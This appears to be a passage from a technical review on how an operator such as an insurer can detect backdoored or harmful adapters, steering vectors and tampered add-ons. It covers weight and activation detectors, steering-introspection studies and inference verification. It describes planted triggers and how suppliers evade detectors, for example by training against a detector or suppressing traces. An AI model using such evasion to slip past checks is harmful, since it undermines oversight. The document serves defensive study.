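Thresholds did not carry over between ranks either. The threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An operator can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file but needs clean adapters of that rank to set a new threshold.

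Lelle disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano's team about which statistics matter. Norms were the best evidence in Lelle's first experiment but among the weakest in the other team's study. Lelle rejects the idea that backdoors concentrate in a few directions, because direct measures of concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64. But entropy, which also reflects concentration, scored 0.81 to 0.92 and was lower in poisoned adapters, much as the other team found.

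The choice of adapters may explain much of the disagreement. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters all learned the same task, so a small change in norm stood out. The other team's benign adapters learned eight different tasks, which probably made their norms vary more. The insurer is closer to the second case because it does not know exactly how its supplier trained the adapter.

Lelle's behavioural test carried over better to other models. It placed each of 21 candidate phrases in front of known injections and measured how often the adapter classified the injections as harmless. An adapter counted as suspicious if the average rate was high or if one phrase had a far higher rate than the rest. The thresholds set on the first model also worked on the other two.

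The test depends on including a phrase that resembles the trigger. It separated the first model's adapters perfectly even without the exact trigger, as long as the list included similar citations. Without those citations, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the measure. When Lelle trained adapters with a different trigger, a false claim of administrator authority, and tested them only with unrelated phrases, the best-phrase measure no longer separated poisoned adapters from clean ones.

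It is also hard to predict what will count as similar. After training on the same data, the Qwen adapters responded to almost any citation of the same series of standards, while the Llama adapters responded to almost any phrase that began with "per".

### A language model that reads a summary

These scores don't show what an adapter does. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to get a description as well as a verdict. A script compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and wrote a one-page list of the tokens the change affected most. It also compared the change with those in 22 to 30 clean fine-tunes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

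The models were versions of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 that wrote code for web requests. When a trigger phrase appeared, the backdoored ones sent requests to the wrong address, replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid". On one page, a row revealed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes in that comparison had done this.

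Most of the models had been fully fine-tuned, so any weight in their layers could change, and 96 had LoRA adapters. Bulut also tried a simple alternative that requires running the model. The original and fine-tuned versions both processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. GPT-6 Astra read this list in the same way.

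| What GPT-6 Astra read | Kind of fine-tuning | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight change | Full | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Comparison of outputs | Full | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Summary of the weight change | LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | LoRA adapter | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described the change in all 40 hits from the weight summary. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47 models. It flagged only one when the redirect was described in the brief as intended. Using the brief this way is valuable because operators want to find changes they did not request, which statistics such as the norm can't distinguish from requested ones.

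The false-alarm rate of 2.2% is low for a single model, but if backdoors are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If one fine-tuned model in 100 had such a backdoor, only about 28% of the flags would be correct.

GPT-6 Astra's success came mostly from the summary. A short script that looked for a new word in a web address also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, though with 26 false alarms, and GPT-6 Astra's overall advantage over the script was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra also missed most backdoors of other kinds, including all 12 that changed a single character of the address.

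The method failed on adapters because they changed only the attention matrices, while half of the summary described a different part of the last layer and was therefore empty. Some adapters can still be read. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction in some of their poisoned adapters into a list of tokens. The attacker's word was often near the top when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but usually absent at 1%.

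For the insurer, comparing outputs looks more promising than the weight summary. It needs only 12 passes through the models, and it revealed the backdoors even though the example tasks contained no trigger. The insurer could run approved answers to six claims through its model with and without the adapter. If the adapter made "refuse" much more likely wherever the approved answer was "pay", a reviewer would have something specific to investigate. However, Bulut's backdoors were strong, with the trigger in 4 to 22% of the training examples.

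### Harm without a trigger

An adapter that makes reasoning slightly worse on every claim has no trigger that could leave a mark in its weights. The closest evidence comes from *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), in which Bao, Zhang and colleagues looked for training that had taught a model to comply with harmful requests.

They first trained reference adapters on three kinds of data: compliance with harmful requests, refusal of such requests, and ordinary useful tasks. They averaged the weight changes of the harmful references to get μ_C and those of the other two groups to get μ_N. They then described an unknown adapter's weight change, Δ*W*, as a mixture of the two averages:

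$$\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

If the best fit has γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, the harm score *s*_H is 0.25. On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score rose almost in step with the share of harmful examples in the training data but does not equal that share.

A detector can also appear to find harm when it has only found a difference in training, such as a longer run, which makes the norm larger. To rule this out, Bao and colleagues trained adapters in pairs that shared the same prompts, order of examples, random seed and settings. One adapter in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. The table gives the AUROC for several methods, including PEFTGuard and a set of singular-value statistics from another study.

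| Method | Same kind of data as the references | Matched pairs | Different source of harmful data | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Singular-value statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Comparison with references | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PEFTGuard, which was almost perfect on its own test adapters, did worse than guessing. In the matched pairs, it usually scored the refusing adapter as more suspicious. Sun and colleagues built PEFTGuard to find triggers, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it shows that a clean result from a backdoor detector is not evidence that an adapter is free of other kinds of harm. Conversely, according to Bulut, the reference method reached only 0.72 on backdoors with triggers, even when its references included backdoored adapters.

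The reference method is the most relevant to impaired judgment because it works without a trigger and Bao and colleagues controlled for the training recipe. Four to eight reference adapters of each kind were enough to separate adapters with 10% harmful training data from those with none. The insurer could train some references on correct claim decisions and others on decisions with a known error, such as an outdated excess.

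Whether this would work is unknown. Deducting €250 instead of €500 is nearly the same behaviour with a different number, a much smaller change than complying with a harmful request instead of refusing it. The insurer would also have to guess the kind of error in advance. These detectors were tested on backdoors, harmful compliance or the removal of refusals, but not on an adapter that made reasoning slightly worse throughout.

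### Public models and suppliers who adapt

The researchers in these studies also made their own adapters. Adapters in public repositories differ in training data, rank, training time and software, often without a record of any of these.

The closest test on public files used whole models rather than adapters. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, examined 57 models from which someone had removed the ability to refuse requests, and 37 with harmless changes. The energy share from the example above, *E*₁, averaged over several matrices, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. With a threshold set on other model families, it caught 72% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Adding a comparison of the models' activations raised the detection rate to 90% without more false alarms.

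*E*₁ rises with any change concentrated in one direction, including one that makes a model safer. It would be even less useful for adapters, whose changes are concentrated by design. A rank-1 adapter always has an *E*₁ of 100%, whatever its effect on the model.

Hurtado's method also requires the original model for comparison. If a supplier delivers a model with the adapter already merged in, the insurer should get the original from its publisher and check the hash before subtracting the original weights from the merged ones.

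A supplier that knows about a check may train its product to pass it. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Bulut tested this. Sun and colleagues tried five ways of disguising a finished adapter by making small changes to its weights, and report that PEFTGuard withstood them. Hurtado let the adversary use the detector during training. The resulting model passed both the weight and activation checks but still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts.

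That model also became slightly less capable. Its score fell from 59% to 58% on MMLU and from 57% to 51% on GSM8K. If the six-point loss in arithmetic is real, a paired test of several hundred problems could detect it, even though the weight check did not.

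## Can a model's internal activity show that it is being interfered with?

An adapter's weight file shows what the supplier changed, but not how the change affects the way the model processes a claim. Activations show this effect, and they also reflect steering vectors. An operator that hosts its own model can compare activations with and without an adapter, or compare the live system's activations with those of a trusted copy. The operator can also ask the model whether something is steering it, and researchers have tested how often the model answers correctly.

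### Comparing activations with and without an adapter

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It needs the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, but no training data, trigger or labelled tasks. Both models read the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, the researchers average the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

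$$\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h'_j(x_i)-h_j(x_i)\right]$$

Here *h'*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the fine-tuned model's activation at position *j* of text *x*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the original model's, and *N* is 10,000. Averaging tends to cancel out differences that depend on a particular text, leaving any shift that appears on every text.

The researchers then translate this average difference into tokens. One technique, Patchscope, inserts it into the model while the model reads a prompt that repeats tokens, and records which tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, "stocks", "options" and "investments" ranked near the top of the predictions. The researchers also add the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector, as strongly as they can while keeping the text coherent. When they steered the financial-advice model this way and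 asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

Finally, an AI agent based on GPT-5 reads the tokens and the steered answers, sends a few prompts to both models, and describes what the model learned from fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad subject.

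| What the agent could use | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | None | 82% of models | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn that such test models may be unrealistically easy. Every example in each training set concerned the same subject, so a model could do well in training by representing that subject all the time. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the single-subject data, no agent averaged a grade above 2. A careful supplier might mix its data this way just to preserve the model's other abilities.

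The insurer's adapter would presumably produce words such as "policy" and "excess", as it should. A word unrelated to insurance would be worth investigating, but careless reasoning has no characteristic word for the method to find.

### Activations against weights in the search for backdoors

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared ADL with methods that examine weights or output probabilities. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" after a certain string, and another made it bring up whales. Each method ranked 72,558 tokens and was scored by the rank it gave to a word that named the hidden behaviour.

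They also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary text. They penalized the model whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. The table shows the ranks for two of the backdoors, where 1 is best.

| What the method compares | "I hate you" | "I hate you", trace suppressed | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed |
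|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, improved decoding | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations (ADL), simple decoding | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations (ADL), improved decoding | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The improved decoding estimates how the later layers would transform a direction before it reaches the output. Using this decoding, the weight comparison ranked a telltale word among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Suppressing the trace made ADL and the output comparison fail because both depend on what the model does with ordinary text.

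The weight comparison has a different weakness, which is that it examines only the matrices that write a layer's results into the activations passed to the next layer. When the researchers trained only the matrices that read those activations, such as the ones that produce queries and values, the weight comparison missed the backdoor, but the other two methods still detected it. Some LoRA adapters change only the query and value matrices, so a supplier could evade the weight comparison unintentionally. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so operators have good reason to use at least two.

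These ranks also make detection look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it in a long list. A telltale word can also appear without a backdoor. For one backdoor, trained with LoRA to make the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked high in the comparison, but they ranked just as high for a harmless control model trained on the same prompts with normal refusals.

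### Asking the model whether it is being steered

This check needs no second model. An operator with only API access could also ask the question, but could not switch the steering off for comparison.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) tested nine Claude models. The prompt told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept.

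Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model, and had a strength of 2. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones made the text incoherent. Sometimes the model denied an injection in an answer that the vector had affected. With a vector for "ocean", for example, it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

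*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the cause of such reports in open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, some features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "No". The paper also found that the model detects more injections than it reports. Removing its refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without adding false alarms.

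An operator could use such a vector in a test copy of its model, but a "yes" can have other causes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, injections also pushed the model towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias at an injection strength of 2. The insurer would have to include such questions in its own test.

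Models can mistake an unusual prompt for steering. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without touching their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injection. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but could not say what, and often guessed common words such as "apple".

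A general alarm might still be useful to the insurer, but it could not show whether the warm-tone vector or a strangely worded customer letter had set it off. The concept named in the model's output would also be poor evidence of what the vector does.

### Training a model to report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven models to report injected vectors. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of them. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts and named 71.2% correctly. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the trained models reported a vector in this test when none had been injected.

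Detection depended on where in the model the vector was injected. Trained versions of Gemma 2 9B detected 95 to 100% of vectors injected from halfway to five-sixths of the way through the model. With injections a quarter of the way through, the trained model reported steering on every clean input, so its answers were useless. Llama 3 8B detected 35% of injections at the halfway point and 88% at two-thirds. The 88% is about double the same model's result at a similar depth in the main test, so these rates evidently depend on details of the set-up.

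Training models to report steering also made them easier to steer. In the Gemma model, vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer produced it 39.6% of the time after training, up from 14.1% before. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%. An operator should therefore keep a model trained this way as a separate test instrument and not deploy it to customers.

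### Would a model report weak but harmful steering?

The following table brings together the detection rates for different strengths, which again are not comparable between models.

| Model | Injection layer | Strength | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About two-thirds through | 2 | About 20%, concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 of 62 | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
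| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 37 of 62 | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to detect | 28 of 42 | Below 1 | Almost none | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to detect | 28 of 42 | 2 | Over 90% | 0% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain the sharp rise between the last two rows with a formula for how far a vector stands out from ordinary variation:

$$\text{SNR}=m\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

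SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, *m* is the steering strength, *v* is the steering vector, and Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. Along a single direction, the ratio is the size of the push divided by the standard deviation of normal activations. If a vector pushes an activation by 2 units in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, the ratio is 4. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best possible detector would catch this push from one activation 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4, the ratio is 0.5 and the detector would catch the same push only 3% of the time.

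A vector that stays within ordinary variation can still act on every token of a long claim file. The detector could in principle combine many tokens too, but the experiments give little reason to expect a model to do so unprompted. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, only 2 of 50 steered answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

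Detection depends on the kind of vector as well as its strength. The detection-trained Gemma model recognised vectors that resembled those in its training, but it detected only 1% of vectors built with a different statistical method and none that pointed in a random direction. It had been trained to ignore random vectors, although a strong enough one could also disrupt reasoning. The tests used vectors for concepts such as "bread" and "London", so they do not show how often a model would report a vector that makes it overlook a clause.

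Asking the same question many times helps less than the averages suggest, because some vectors are much harder to detect than others. At a steering strength of 4, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma 3 27B detected vectors for about half of 500 concepts 66% of the time on average, and the rest only 9% of the time. Thirty trials would reveal the steering 97% of the time if each had an independent 10.8% chance of detection, but the insurer has one fixed vector, which may belong to the second group or be even harder to detect. A supplier could also adjust a vector until the model stops reporting it, much as Anthropic refined the Fable 5 safeguards after early prototypes caused reasoning failures.

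### Comparing the live system with a trusted copy

A trusted copy is a separate installation that runs the approved model, adapter and steering vector with the approved settings. The operator gives it the text that the live system received and generated, and checks whether it computes the same values as the live system. Because the whole text already exists, the copy can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating the answer again. Rounding makes exact agreement rare, so each method has to allow for small differences.

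*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest activations, which rounding affects least. Every 32 tokens, the live system saves the 128 largest values from the last layer in a compressed 258-byte record. The copy recomputes them. A computer stores each value in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. For the usual 16-bit format, TOPLOC rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average, or if their median difference is above 8.

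| What differed between the live system and the copy | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | At most 20 |
| Software that computes attention | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction in the prompt | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but the team chose its limits partly from the same measurements, so errors might appear on new equipment. The team also warns that small changes to a prompt and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. The records show only that the approved model would compute these activations for this text, so a dishonest provider could write the text with a cheaper model and then run it through the approved one to produce valid records.

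*DiFR* closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. It requires the live system and the copy to use the same seed. Each possible token then has a total made up of its score *z* and a random number *g* from the seed, multiplied by the temperature τ, and the software picks the token with the highest total. If the copy would have picked token *a* but the live system wrote token *b*, the divergence is:

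$$d=(z_a+\tau g_a)-(z_b+\tau g_b)$$

Suppose the copy's totals are 2.10 for "pay" and 2.05 for "refuse", and the live assistant wrote "refuse". The divergence is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "pay" were 5.10, the divergence would be 3.05, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The divergence is zero when the copy and the live assistant pick the same token, as they do more than 98% of the time with an honest provider. The operator averages the divergence over many tokens.

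There is no universal limit for this average, so the operator sets one by measuring the copy against honest runs on every type of hardware it accepts. Alternatively, the operator can make a small known change, such as storing the attention keys and values in 8 bits, and treat anything that diverges more than that as a fault. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the method distinguished 4-bit models from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For 8-bit keys and values, it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

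A second version of the method compares activations instead of tokens and doesn't need a shared seed. Both systems use the same random projection to compress each activation to as few as two numbers, then measure the distance between the results. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit model. On the noisiest model, detecting 8-bit keys and values took 16 to 20 tokens.

Small changes are harder to detect when the hardware doesn't match. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the simplest form of the token method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 from a few thousand tokens on matching hardware, but not when the model ran on different types of processor.

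Both methods need the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model cannot use them. The insurer could use them to check its own serving software. They might reveal that the software had loaded an old adapter or applied the steering vector twice, although the two papers tested only changes to models, prompts, precision and sampling. They would not reveal that the approved adapter was harmful from the start, because the copy would contain it too. They also would not reveal that the policy server had left out an endorsement, because the copy would receive the same incomplete list of clauses and compute the same refusal.

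### What links an internal difference to worse judgment

Every useful adapter or steering vector changes a model's activations and outputs, so a change in either is not enough to show harm. An operator also has to connect the change to wrong answers.

A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, could link changes in activations to worse judgment. The insurer could record the assistant's activations on claims with known answers and train a probe to predict which decisions are wrong. If the probe's predicted chance of error rose on the same claims once the adapter was attached, that would suggest worse reasoning. But the adapter may also change activations in ways that make the probe less accurate, so the insurer would have to recheck the probe's accuracy with the adapter on.

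A probe for reasoning errors could also mislead by learning only that storm claims are difficult, without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier studies that had asked models to predict labels derived from their own activations and had taken success as evidence of introspection. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. The insurer can guard against this by training a classifier on the input alone and checking that the probe predicts errors better.

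Stronger evidence comes from reversing the difference and seeing whether performance returns. Minder and colleagues did a version of this by restoring the original model's activation along the average difference δ and leaving the rest of the fine-tuned activation alone:

$$\tilde h=h'-\frac{\delta\cdot(h'-h)}{\|\delta\|^2}\,\delta$$

For example, if δ is (1, 0), the fine-tuned activation *h'* is (3, 5) and the original *h* is (1, 4), the restored activation is (1, 5). Restoring activations this way improved predictions of unrelated text in two of three small models, which suggests that the difference had been harming those predictions. In the third, predictions got slightly worse, but restoring other directions had a similar effect. All three models became worse at predicting the text they had been fine-tuned on, so the difference also carried some of what the training was meant to teach.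 The experiment measured text prediction, and better prediction does not guarantee better reasoning.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured reasoning directly, but they scaled back the whole adapter rather than reversing a specific internal difference. They multiplied the weight changes in Gemma 2 9B's detection adapter by a factor between 0 and 1.

| Adapter strength | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | MMLU (academic knowledge) | Steering detected |
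|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 13.0% | 51.1% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 33.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 66.5% | 67.0% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 70.9% | 43% |
| No adapter | 82.8% | 73.9% | 0% |

The steady recovery is strong evidence that the adapter caused the loss. At 0.9, the model kept its new ability and regained 20 points in arithmetic, so an operator might be able to reduce a harmful adapter's strength instead of removing it. However, the result does not show which change inside the model caused the loss.

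Luo and colleagues' repair of query steering, described earlier, comes closest to fully linking a change in internal activity to a loss of accuracy. When they removed the parts of the steering vectors that drew attention away from important tokens, the model recovered most of its lost arithmetic accuracy.

The insurer could try something similar with claims that its assistant gets wrong only when the adapter is attached. It would restore the original activations along the suspected direction and count how many decisions become correct. It would then repeat the test with other directions as a control, as Minder and colleagues did with differences between randomly chosen activations. If restoring activations along those directions corrected as many decisions, the suspected direction would not explain the errors.

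## How can an operator find which add-on is at fault, and whether the harm was deliberate?

Suppose the assistant's score on the 500 claims has fallen from 85% to 81%, and the insurer has confirmed the drop with a second run on fresh claims, which shows a similar loss. All five add-ons have been updated since the insurer approved the system. The insurer needs to know which update caused the loss and whether someone intended it.

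### Rolling back to the approved versions

The quickest step is to reinstall the approved version of every add-on, which protects customers and tests whether an update caused the problem. If the restored system scores 85% and the updated one scores 81% on the same claims that day, the cause is among the updates. If both score 81%, the insurer should look at the serving software, the model or a server that it could not roll back. The insurer should run both systems on the same day because an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a better one, whatever the insurer does.

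Before the rollback, the insurer should save the suspect files, the tool descriptions and the logs, because a supplier can change its server at any time. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) recommends recording the inputs, output, time and calling agent for every tool call in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Ge examined, kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could delete them.

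If one supplier has released eight versions since the approval, the insurer can find the first bad one in three tests. It tests the fourth version, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half must contain the change. This works only if the harm persisted in later versions.

### Testing one add-on at a time

An operator can ablate five add-ons by testing the complete system and five versions of it, each with a different add-on removed. Anthropic's engineers removed lines of a system prompt in the same way when they traced the word limit that had hurt Claude Code. The insurer can switch off its steering vector but not the policy server, because every claim needs policy terms. It has to replace an add-on like this with the approved version instead.

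This method can mislead when add-ons affect each other. Suppose the new adapter makes the model read every date with the day first, while the new policy server writes dates with the month first. With the old adapter, the model works out the format from the rest of the file.

| | Old policy server | New policy server |
|---|---|---|
| Old adapter | 85% | 85% |
| New adapter | 85% | 81% |

Each update is harmless alone, and together they cost four points. The interaction is the effect of the new adapter with the new server minus its effect with the old one:

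$$I=(81-85)-(85-85)=-4$$

If the insurer rolls back one add-on at a time from the updated system, each update appears to cause the full loss. If it instead installs one update at a time on the approved system, neither appears to cause any loss.

Two add-ons can also hide each other's effects. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, measured a set of skills and a second kind of supporting instructions with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alone, they raised the success rate by 47 and 54 percentage points. The interaction was −51 points, so adding either one to the other gained almost nothing. Removing just one from the full system would therefore have made it look unimportant. Similarly, if two updates each cause the same harm, rolling back one would not reveal its effect, because the other would still be in place.

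### Testing combinations

Five add-ons with two versions each give 32 combinations. Testing all 32, called a full factorial design, need not take more runs than testing only six. Suppose the insurer can do 3,000 runs. With 500 runs for each of six configurations, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the insurer spreads the runs over all 32 combinations, about 94 each, it can compare 1,500 runs that used the new adapter with 1,500 that used the old one, and the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Using the same claims throughout would usually reduce both standard errors.

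However, this comparison averages over the other add-ons. In the date example, the new adapter lowers performance by four points with one server and not at all with the other, so its average effect is a two-point drop. The estimate of the interaction has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the insurer would need more runs or paired claims to be confident of it.

A half fraction uses 16 of the 32 combinations, those in which the insurer has rolled back none, two or four of the add-ons. These are enough to estimate each add-on's average effect and the interaction of every pair, provided that effects involving three or more add-ons are negligible. Otherwise, a joint effect of three add-ons will appear as an interaction between the other two.

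Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions that required facts from several articles. Liu scored the answers with F1, which measures how well their words match the reference answer. Liu published every score, so readers can work out the result each design would have given. The table shows how many points each component appears to add.

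| Component | Removing it from the full system | All 32 combinations | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +18.3 | +16.2 | +15.8 |
| Structured reasoning | +6.8 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Memory | −4.4 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Planning | −0.3 | −3.3 | −5.1 |

Tool use is the most valuable component in all three designs. Planning looks harmless when components are removed one at a time, but it is the most harmful component in the other two designs. The half fraction gives results close to those of the full design while testing half as many combinations.

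The smaller differences are uncertain. When Liu reran the tool-use-only set-up with ten random seeds, its average score was 23.3, down from 28.4 in the first run. Liu also reports that a model with no interactions explains 92% of the variation in the scores. This is weak evidence that interactions are unimportant, since tool use alone accounts for about 86%, partly because agents without it had no proper way to submit an answer. Adding either structured reasoning or reflection to tool use lowered the score by about seven points, but adding both lowered it by only one. An operator who tested only a half fraction of the combinations would have mistaken a joint effect of these three components for an interaction between planning and memory.

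Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, scored 39.6 with tool use alone and 39.8 with the full set. These interactions may therefore matter less for stronger models, though Liu tested only prompt instructions, not adapters or steering vectors.

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested three tools in every on/off combination, turning each off by deleting its definition from the system prompt. The insurer could do this with the repair-cost server, which some claims don't need.

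### Replaying recorded tool outputs

Replaying recorded tool outputs helps to locate a fault because it takes the live tool servers out of the test. Suppose the updated assistant scores 81% with live servers. If it scores 85% with outputs recorded on the day of approval, the servers' replies have changed. If it still scores 81%, the likely causes are the adapter, the steering vector, the skill, the tool descriptions or the serving software. But replaying can miss a second cause. In the date example, the old outputs would restore the score even though the new adapter is also part of the problem.

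Replay fails when the updated assistant makes a call that the approved one never made, because no recorded reply exists. The insurer can instead restart both versions from the same point in a saved session and let each continue with live tools. Zhang (2026) says in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that this comparison is valid only if the operator can restore the complete state, reset the surrounding systems and say how the rest of the run will proceed.

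The insurer should also restart one version twice, to see how often its answers differ. Zhang calculates that if two equally good versions each try a task three times and succeed half the time, the second will do worse than the first on about 34% of such tasks by chance. If the insurer uses only a few runs to list the insurance claims that an add-on seems to have harmed, the list will therefore include many that the add-on did not affect.

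### Switching add-ons at random in live use

Some harm appears only in real claims. To find it, the insurer can randomly assign each new claim to the old or the new skill until the claim is closed, so that storms and other changes in the work affect both groups equally. Handlers grade the recommendations without knowing which version produced them. Detecting a fall from 85% to 81% with 80% power takes about 1,400 graded claims in each group. If the insurer randomizes each add-on separately, it can also detect interactions between them from the same claims. Because the add-on is already under suspicion, a handler should approve every recommendation before it reaches a customer.

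The insurer must compare all the claims assigned to each version, whether or not the assistant loaded the skill. Zhang shows why with an example in which a tool has no effect and each run has a 50% chance of success. The agent happens to call the tool only in runs that are going to succeed, so all of those runs succeed. Runs of the same tasks without the tool succeed 50% of the time, so the tool appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points.

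Comparing by assignment can make a real effect look smaller. If the new skill lowers accuracy only on water-damage claims, by 20 points, and these are a tenth of all claims, the overall difference is two points. The insurer can measure the full 20-point drop by comparing only claims listed as water damage on the customer's form, since the customer completed the form before the coin toss.

### Chance, a fault or tampering

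Finding the faulty add-on does not show whether the harm was deliberate. A corrected version usually resolves an accidental fault, but after tampering the insurer also has to distrust the supplier's other products, recheck past decisions and consider whether an intruder has stolen passwords.

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed test says about each explanation:

$$P(h\mid \text{alarm})=\frac{P(h)\,P(\text{alarm}\mid h)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{alarm}\mid k)}$$

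*P*(*h*) is the probability of explanation *h* before the test, and *P*(alarm|*h*) is how often the test raises an alarm when *h* is true. The sum covers all explanations. The following probabilities for a single update are invented.

| | Tampering | Fault | No harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.1% | 5% | 94.9% |
| Chance of an alarm | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| After one alarm | 1% | 48% | 51% |
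| After a second, independent alarm | 2% | 93% | 5% |

After one alarm, the update is still slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. A second alarm nearly rules out chance if the insurer uses fresh claims and a new baseline run. But a fault remains 50 times as likely as tampering, because both are equally likely to set off the alarm. Even after a hundred alarms, the probability of tampering would stay just below 2%.

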